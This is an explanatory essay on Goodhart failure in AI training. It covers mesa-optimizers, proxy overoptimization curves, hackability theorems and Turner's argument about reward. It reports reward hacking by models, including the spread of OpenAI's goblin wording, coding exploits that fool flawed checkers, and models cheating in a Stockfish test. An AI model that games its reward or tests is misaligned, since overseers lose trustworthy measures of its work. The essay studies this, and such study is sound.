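# Optimized artifacts and optimizers as sources of Goodhart failure

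## What is the difference between a system that was optimized and a system that optimizes?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once people or machines push hard to raise it. It is a persistent problem in machine learning because training a system means raising a number that seldom captures everything the designers want. A Goodhart failure occurs when the number keeps rising while what it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

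AI safety researchers disagree about what a system has to contain before it can fail in this way. Some have in mind a system that considers possible actions, works out how each would score, and takes the best. Others have in mind one without this step, which only has habits that training strengthened because they scored well. The term "optimized artifact" covers anything that strong optimization has shaped, whether or not it optimizes anything itself.

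### Training toward a measure

Suppose a firm wants a program that answers questions about tenancy law correctly. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a question, it assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the firm draws one according to those probabilities. The mapping from what the system observes to what it does or writes is called the policy.

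Correctness is expensive to check because a lawyer would have to read every answer. So the firm writes a scoring program that awards points for citations to statutes, a definite conclusion, and adequate length, all of which a computer can check. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. It is also the reward, the number the training algorithm uses to change the policy.

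The algorithm makes those changes by gradient descent. The network produces a batch of answers and the scoring program marks them. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a tiny increase or decrease would make the high-scoring answers more likely. It moves every weight slightly in the better direction and starts again with a fresh batch. (The "descent" is on a quantity called the loss, which here goes down as the average reward goes up.) After thousands of rounds, the weights encode a policy whose answers score well, though nobody wrote that policy line by line. The firm can now delete the scoring program without changing how the policy answers.

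### When the measure stops working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities.

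*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through an example in which a model can give three answers to a question. Each answer has a true quality and a score for something irrelevant, such as polish. The proxy gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to the irrelevant score.

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Polish | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
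| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the better of the two common answers higher, so anyone who spot-checked the untrained model would think the proxy was sound. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score even raises average quality, from 0.74 to 0.84. With a hundred draws, average quality drops to about 0.47, because the sample includes the rare bad answer, C, 87% of the time, and C has the highest proxy score. Training pushed to its limit produces C every time, which raises the average proxy score from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers quality to 0.40. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern at full scale. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in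 the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case similar to the tenancy example, in an experiment that trained legal reasoning models with a proxy built from surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 calls to the reward function, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, and every surface feature moved in the direction the proxy rewarded. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training, while the proxy averaged 1.02.

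That model got no better and, by this measure, no worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, and contrast it with a strong form in which further optimization does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The top-scoring answer out of a million either is superb or got its score from an enormous error, and if such errors are more common than superb answers, selecting harder mostly selects for errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports this pattern across several probability distributions. Optimization is useful while extreme quality is more common than extreme error, then becomes useless and finally harmful as extreme errors grow more common.

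### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Most of the vocabulary for describing what happens inside a policy comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the weights for ones that lower the loss.

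Gradient descent may sometimes produce a network that itself runs a search. Gradient descent is then the base optimizer, and the network is a second optimizer, called the mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one level above. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a small agent within its weights.

The tenancy program would be a mesa-optimizer if, on reading a question, it generated several candidate answers internally, rated each by some criterion and wrote out the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call that criterion the mesa-objective. Training, not a programmer, selects it for producing good scores, and it may differ from the base objective, which here is the reward. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that plans routes to red things does as well in training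 as one that plans routes to doors, but it does worse in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the base objective to what the designers intend, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. The failures in the legal experiment and the three-answer example are failures of outer alignment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes two similar gaps in trained systems in general, where the system does not fully satisfy its learning objective and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal.

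Why would training produce a searcher at all? Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it has no use for search. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strong programs of 2019 ran an explicit search over moves. Hubinger and colleagues put the contrast into a toy model. Training has a budget of optimization power P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies still in play. The environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. Equipping the policy to do x bits of searching at run time costs f(x) bits of the budget, and whatever is left has to be spread over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

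(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If each extra bit of run-time search costs more than the last, the sum is greatest at the point where one more bit would cost N bits of training. When N is small, it pays to tune responses in advance. When N is huge, it pays to build a searcher and let it work out each case as it comes. The authors say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, and their whole case for mesa-optimization was theoretical; they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

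*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the term and explains it in nearly the same way. It adds that the effect could arise in any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, including one trained only to predict the next word.

### Bottle caps, thermostats and chess engines

The requirement that an optimizer perform search goes back to a puzzle from Daniel Filan, an AI researcher. His examples suggest that a thing can make an outcome much more likely without optimizing for it. A cap screwed onto a bottle keeps the water from evaporating or spilling, but it is just a rigid object of the right shape. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, and adds a harder one in case the cap seems too simple to be a fair test. Filan would earn no money without his liver, but it would be odd to call the liver a bank-balance optimizer.

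Hubinger and colleagues also use the bottle cap as an example. They point out that a human designer did the optimizing beforehand, by searching through possible devices for one that would hold water in. One can always write down an objective that the cap maximizes, namely behaving like a bottle cap, but doing so isn't useful. In their view, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. Hubinger later defended this choice to Filan on the podcast AXRP, arguing that to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, one needs some idea of how an optimizer works internally.

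Alex Flint defines an "optimizing system" by how it moves, not by the algorithm it runs. It is a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps correct the error. A ball in a valley also qualifies, though nothing in it searches. The bottle cap does not, because nothing brings back a water molecule that is moved outside the bottle. Flint applies the definition to the whole system and declines to say which part does the optimizing. He gives the example of a tree, which will grow back after someone cuts it off at the trunk but has no identifiable "engine" of optimization.

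Demski objected that the 2019 definition covered only half of the subject. Demski's *Selection vs Control* splits optimization into two clusters. A selection process tries out explicit options and gets feedback on each, and only the final choice matters. Natural selection and gradient descent belong here, though gradient descent is a less clear case. Readers of *Optimisation*, a later essay on a related distinction, objected that gradient descent keeps no pool of candidates to cull, while others replied that it in effect chooses among all the small steps open to it. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. It must steer by what its sensors detect, and every decision counts. Demski presents the two as loose clusters and admits to still being somewhat confused about them.

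The table applies the three definitions to some simple systems. The authors classify some of these systems themselves, and the other classifications follow from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Searches internally? | Returns to a target after a disturbance? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither; it has no real sensors or actuators |
| Thermostat, with heater and room | No | Yes | Control |
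| Chess engine that searches moves | Yes | Yes, within limits: it plays toward a win whatever the replies | Control, with selection inside |
| Network that labels images | In general, no | No | Neither; it steers nothing |
| Network that steers a robot | Depends on the computation it learned | Yes, if it recovers when pushed | Control; selection only if it also searches |

Everyone agrees about the cap and the chess engine, but not about the thermostat. An ordinary thermostat has an explicit target, the temperature on the dial, but it never compares alternative actions, so it fails the search test but passes the other two. Demski's missile is harder to classify. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate how to reach it, but if it does so by formula, it still has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense. Hubinger and colleagues say a plant carries out heuristics that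 evolution selected in advance, whereas Demski calls it relatively agentic, something like a very complex thermostat.

Trained networks are the case that matters for Goodhart's law, and they can fall on either side of this distinction. A policy that reliably steers toward high scores, recovers from setbacks and copes with new starting points would count as an optimizing system for Flint and a controller for Demski. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal computation, which its behavior may not reveal. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce this, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Demski thought that a controller with no selection inside might still be severely misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal.

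The same uncertainty arises in work on Goodhart's law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe causal Goodhart, which can occur without the policy manipulating the proxy. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may come to reward length, and selecting on the proxy then yields longer answers that are no better. They also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy does manipulate the proxy. They did not expect to see it because they judged their models too weak to carry out such a strategy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

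A Goodhart failure requires optimization, and in a trained system gradient descent supplies plenty. In the strict sense, an optimizer is something that searches for what scores high. The open question is whether Goodhart failure requires the trained policy to be an optimizer in this sense, or only to have been shaped by one.

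## Can training alone produce a policy that exploits a flawed measure?

To find out, we can take a policy that plainly does no search, train it on a flawed proxy, and see what it does. The policy below is an invented example, small enough to write out in full, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A model faces one question and can respond in four ways.

| Response | Starting probability | Proxy | True value |
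|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hedge | 0.245 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with an invented quotation | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0 |

The proxy scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how human raters would score a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' judgments train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the policy. The raters in this example like confidence, so the reward model gives hedges low scores and confident mistakes scores that are too high. It still ranks the two common responses correctly, and they make up almost 95% of what the untrained policy writes. The untrained policy averages 0.543 on the proxy and 0.823 in true value.

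To respond, the policy draws one of the four responses at random with the probabilities in the table. It has no access to the scores and never compares responses.

### What one update does

Behind each probability sits an adjustable number called a logit, and raising a response's logit makes that response more likely. Policy gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, adjust the logits in four steps:

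1. The policy draws a response. Suppose it is the confident wrong answer.
2. The reward model scores it at 0.9.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score, 0.543, which leaves an excess of 0.357.
4. The algorithm raises the logit of the drawn response by the excess times (1 − its probability), and lowers every other logit by the excess times that response's own probability. A learning rate scales all of these changes.

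With a learning rate of 1, this single draw raises the probability of the confident wrong answer from 5% to 8.3% on the next draw. Drawing a response that scores below average lowers that response's probability.

Over many draws, the average push on a response's logit comes to

p × (r − average r)

where p is the response's current probability and r its proxy score. At the start, that is +0.040 for the careful answer, −0.059 for the hedge, +0.018 for the confident wrong answer and +0.0015 for the invented quotation. So the main effect of early training is to replace hedges with careful answers, which is what the designers wanted. But the average score rises as training goes on, and once it passes 0.6, the careful answer itself scores below average. From then on, every update pushes it down, and the confident wrong answer takes over.

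Training compares scores only in step 3, outside the policy. The trained policy is still a list of four probabilities.

### Training compared with searching

Left alone, this process ends with the confident wrong answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average over the responses the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which the example copies: each episode is one prompt and one response, and training maximizes the reward model's score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. If τ is that multiple, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Rafailov,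 Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also use:

p ∝ p0 · exp(r/τ)

Here p0 is the starting probability. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and so more optimization.

| Policy | Careful | Hedge | Confident wrong | Invented quotation | Mean proxy | Mean true value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.543 | 0.823 | 0 |
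| Trained, τ = 1 | 73.3% | 19.0% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.566 | 0.828 | 0.01 |
| Trained, τ = 0.3 | 74.7% | 9.6% | 14.5% | 1.2% | 0.618 | 0.795 | 0.12 |
| Trained, τ = 0.1 | 39.4% | 0.7% | 56.5% | 3.4% | 0.776 | 0.397 | 1.19 |
| Trained, τ = 0.05 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 3.4% | 0.889 | 0.032 | 2.70 |
| Best of 16 from the start | 40.4% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 0.777 | 0.404 | 1.20 |

Light training helps a little, but with further training the proxy keeps rising while true value falls almost to nothing. This is a Goodhart failure in the strong sense.

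The system in the last row keeps the untrained policy and adds a simple search at run time, called best-of-n sampling. It draws sixteen responses each time, has the reward model score them all and returns the highest scorer. The sixteen draws have a 56% chance of including at least one confident wrong answer, and the system returns one whenever that happens. On this question with this scorer, it gives nearly the same responses at nearly the same rates as the policy trained at τ = 0.1, which does no search, and loses the same amount of true value. The two would behave differently if someone changed the scorer without retraining. If the change were a patch against confident wrong answers, the invented quotation would become the highest scorer.

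Four responses are enough to show that training alone can produce a policy that exploits a flawed measure. How often this happens, and how badly, depends on the proxies and policies that people use in practice.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

One might hope to avoid the problem with a proxy that is merely incomplete, one that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. With J1 for the average proxy reward and J2 for the average true reward, that means two policies π and π′ with

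J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's ranking, so it is unhackable.

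That second proxy is safe only if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that always cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 in true value. A policy that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time scores 1.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true value is lower.

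Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal reward therefore lie on straight lines or flat planes, and unless the proxy's planes are parallel to the true reward's, some small change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. The same is true among policies that already score close to the maximum, because there is still room for that small change. But if only a finite list of policies is allowed, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

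Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search process, such as gradient descent, that tends to move toward policies with higher proxy reward. In their theory, the base optimizer does this search. Their definition uses only a policy's average rewards, so the theorem applies equally to a lookup table and a planner.

The definition is very strict, as its authors acknowledge. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to reach either of them. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on human values. Nobody needs to worry that training will find such a policy. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if training is very unlikely to exploit it. The proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

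### Why true reward rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often optimizing a proxy reduces the true reward. They built thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids, cliffs to avoid and branching trees, and gave each a randomly chosen true reward. They then blended the true reward with a second random one in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from it. For each proxy, they computed policies under increasing optimization pressure and measured the true reward, which fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. The policies were tables of action probabilities that a separate algorithm had computed in advance, so search at run time did not cause the drop.

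The explanation is geometric. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and the corners belong to policies that never act at random. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of that reward the further its point lies in that direction.

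Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. A policy that starts inside the solid and moves straight along the proxy's direction then also gains true reward until it hits a face. From there it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true reward starts to fall. This can happen each time the path hits another face and turns, so the risk grows as optimization continues. The risk is smaller when the proxy is close to the true reward.

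This picture also gives a rule for when to stop training. If θ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. But because it guards against the worst true reward consistent with θ, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It also needs a trustworthy value for θ, which in practice means knowing roughly how wrong the proxy is.

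### The curves for language models

A language model can write too many different responses for anyone to map the solid. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead measured the rise and fall directly. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human raters. It labeled the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

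They did this both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and each gave a hump with its own shape. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, the fitted curves are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Near the start, the α term dominates and quality rises. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1), after which more optimization makes the responses worse. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran n up to 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the origin, where it has an infinite slope.

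Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mostly to different causes. Suppose the proxy were the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise. The true score would rise by only a fraction of the gain in proxy score, namely Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true score and Z the noise, but it would not fall. They attribute the shortfall in α mostly to this effect. The downturn needs another cause, and they attribute most of β to optimization pushing responses into regions where the reward model had no training data. Larger reward models had smaller β.

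Best-of-n searches at run time, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning writes its response directly. KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with log n for best-of-n and with the square of the number of training steps for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence both to improve and to overshoot. But when gold score is plotted against the proxy score, which both methods optimize, the two curves look much alike, and reinforcement learning peaks at a somewhat higher gold score. The four-response table shows roughly this pattern.

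Nobody looked inside those trained policies, so the experiment can't rule out that they did some searching of their own. One result hints that they didn't. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the exploitation depended on a policy working out where the reward model was weak, the larger one should have been better at it. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

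The 2022 experiments computed the KL of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can greatly overestimate the true divergence. In one case, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the four-response table with n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 and the exact value is 1.20.

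Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump without a separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones. As the penalty on drift got weaker, the win rate rose and then fell, and with weak penalties the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the hump.

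The penalty on drift is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The 2022 experiments found that it acted like early stopping, halting optimization sooner without improving the best result, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it was. The reward models the researchers tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, and with such errors a suitably relaxed penalty does lead to real gains.

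The newest revision concerns data. The 2022 paper reported that more preference data helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL the policy may use. Once K exceeds roughly log M, extra optimization has no more information to draw on and risks only overfitting the proxy. The returns to data are also slow, since squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fit was close, explaining between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality, although for the smallest proxy with noisy labels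 a plain log M did slightly better.

Aouad and colleagues got the same law from best-of-n sampling and from reweighting responses by exp(β·r), which is the formula from the four-response example with β = 1/τ. They applied the formula to thousands of real responses per prompt. This is still an idealization, because they reweighted samples from the starting model and did not train a new one.

### A reward for nerdiness, and then goblins

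All of these experiments either simulate the true reward or use a model as judge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from products that millions of people use. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. In ChatGPT, use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause.

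One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to puncture pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

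So far this is the four-response example with a sillier exploit. The reward stood for a playful style, a creature metaphor was a cheap way to get a good score, and training made it more common. What the example leaves out is that a real network doesn't keep a separate table for every prompt. The same weights produce all its responses, so a change made under one prompt can show up under others. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as goblins became more frequent there during training, they also became more frequent without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Then the model's own outputs went into later training data. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for the supervised part of GPT-5.5's training and found many with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

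GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to mention them less.

Goblins did little harm, and OpenAI published no measure of how much worse the responses became, so this is a mild Goodhart failure. It is a useful case because the mechanism is plain. The Nerdy reward never applied in ordinary conversations, so mentioning goblins there brought no reward. A habit that training strengthened in one setting and that spread to others explains those mentions much better than a policy choosing words for their score. OpenAI didn't examine the model's internal computation, so this is an inference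 from behavior.

### Training has to stumble on the exploit

The formula for the average push on a logit also limits what training can exploit, because the push is proportional to p, the probability the policy already gives the response. An exploit the policy never tries is never scored or reinforced, however high it would have scored. If the two wrong answers in the four-response example had each started at a probability of one in a million, training would need hundreds of thousands of draws on average before scoring either. Even the ideal policy at τ = 0.05 would give the two a combined probability of less than 0.1%, instead of 97%.

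EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran into this limit when it deliberately tried to produce reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward in ways its designers didn't intend. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed program for checking solutions, and a secure checker shows which solutions really work. Some exploits are as simple as putting a particular string in a comment. The problem descriptions contain hints, written as specifications or error messages, that could in principle let a model deduce the exploit.

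The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and varied the set-up many times. Hacking grew very slowly if at all, and in one run it grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that growth was not real hacking, because some of the flawed checkers had too few tests and passed honest but buggy solutions. Hacking grew quickly only when the prompt told the models to look for exploits, a set-up the group considered too unlike ordinary training to be worth studying.

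A second experiment measured the ability to find exploits separately from the tendency to try them. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that reinforcement learning had few exploits to reinforce because Qwen seldom tried them unprompted.

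A policy that searches could have an advantage because it might find an exploit at run time that it never tried in training. A policy without search depends on the behavior sampled during training and any related behavior that its shared weights produce.

The limit varies a great deal between models and environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to reward hack when trained on a large set of exploitable coding environments, some of which the researchers designed to make the hacks as varied as possible. The reward hacking carried over only partly to new situations. The models cheated in a test involving the chess program Stockfish, but they sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers.

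## Does a trained policy aim at its reward?

None of the policies described so far needed to aim at reward. A list of four probabilities can't aim at anything, and ChatGPT mentioned goblins in conversations where doing so brought it no reward. Even so, people who work on AI often say that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. Some have concluded that a clever system of this kind might take control of whatever produces the reward and stop doing its job, which is usually called wireheading.

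In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the premise that a trained policy aims at its reward. He says he had believed it himself, even with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning.

### What reward does, on Turner's account

Turner starts from the policy gradient update, in which the reward only sets how far the weights move toward repeating what the policy just did. The policy isn't told to get more reward. Because the word "reward" has pleasant associations, Turner suggests reading it as "cognition-updater".

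One of Turner's examples is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that these friends are fun or that the pizza shop is nearby. Thoughts about reward are strengthened only if the person was having them. Someone who went out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be would become slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this process could lead someone to care about little besides reward, but he sees no reason to expect that by default.

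He then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the network was running at the time, which were mostly about trash. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. Turner doubts it would then press the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened acting for the sake of updates. If the robot steers toward tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because repeated presses would train it to press the button and ignore trash.

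Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza and the reward is pleasure, that means preferring the pleasure without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure. The definition depends only on choices, so a reward optimizer need not run a search or represent reward. The term therefore differs from Hubinger and colleagues' "mesa-optimizer". A maze agent that plans routes to red doors searches, but it may be indifferent to reward. A system with a fixed rule for going wherever reward is available could be a reward optimizer without searching.

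Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximize their fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward in training. In the maze where every door is red, training favors heading for doors and heading for red things exactly as much as it favors aiming at reward.

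Another objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything. A person who explored that thoroughly would end up crossing the world to take whichever drug was most rewarding. Real training explores far less. EleutherAI, for example, found that its models seldom tried the available exploits. An agent that never presses the button gets no update toward pressing it.

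Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. He still expects trained agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and says some people clearly care about reward for its own sake. He also wrote that starting from a pretrained language model would change the analysis in ways he had not yet worked out.

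The essay's logical point is that a policy doesn't aim at reward merely because training selected it for getting reward. Its forecast is that policies trained this way won't in practice come to care mainly about reward. Both are compatible with training that produces exploits. If the person with the button carelessly pressed it when the robot threw away clean laundry too, the robot would learn to throw away clean laundry, whether or not it cared about the button being pressed.

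Where Goodhart's law is concerned, Turner goes too far in advising researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize, on the grounds that training won't produce a system that maximizes it. The policy in the four-response example wasn't trying to maximize anything, and training on a flawed proxy still ruined it, so designers do have to worry about how the reward ranks responses that are rare now.

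### Is reward the target of something else?

Several critics replied that Turner's title is ambiguous, because reward can be the target of the training algorithm without being the target of the policy it trains. Biologists can similarly say that evolution optimizes fitness without claiming that rabbits do. On this view, researchers who say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward are usually making a correct claim about the algorithm.

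The ambiguity matters in practice. Turner describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, at a workshop where Bengio had presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. Turner says Bengio was incredulous that anyone would disagree. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner was sure that Bengio had made the stronger claim in his slides, that trained policies are themselves reward maximizers, but adds that Bengio later seemed to back down from it.

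The people who train policies also aim for high reward. They compare algorithms and keep those whose policies score highest. If policies that aimed at reward scored better than policies with useful habits, this process would favor algorithms that produce them, even if nobody intended it. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it doesn't refute the logical point, because it depends on which kind of policy actually scores better.

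Other critics pointed to systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks ahead through possible continuations while it plays. A neural network estimates how promising each position is, and the program evaluates a move by averaging the estimates for the positions it explores after that move. The network learned its estimates from games that ended in a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The critics say that such a system literally optimizes reward. Given enough time, its search would reach the ends of games and correct the network's errors. Go programs that search this way gave up territory when ahead, to make the win safer, and took big risks when behind, because only the result counted.

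Turner disagreed that even AlphaZero aims at its reward. In his view, most of its strength comes from the network, whose estimates reflect past rewards, and the search maximizes those estimates, not the reward itself. He granted that reward would be the target if most of the system's strength came from searching on the reward signal directly. He suspected that the deciding factor is how much of a system's computation is search at run time.

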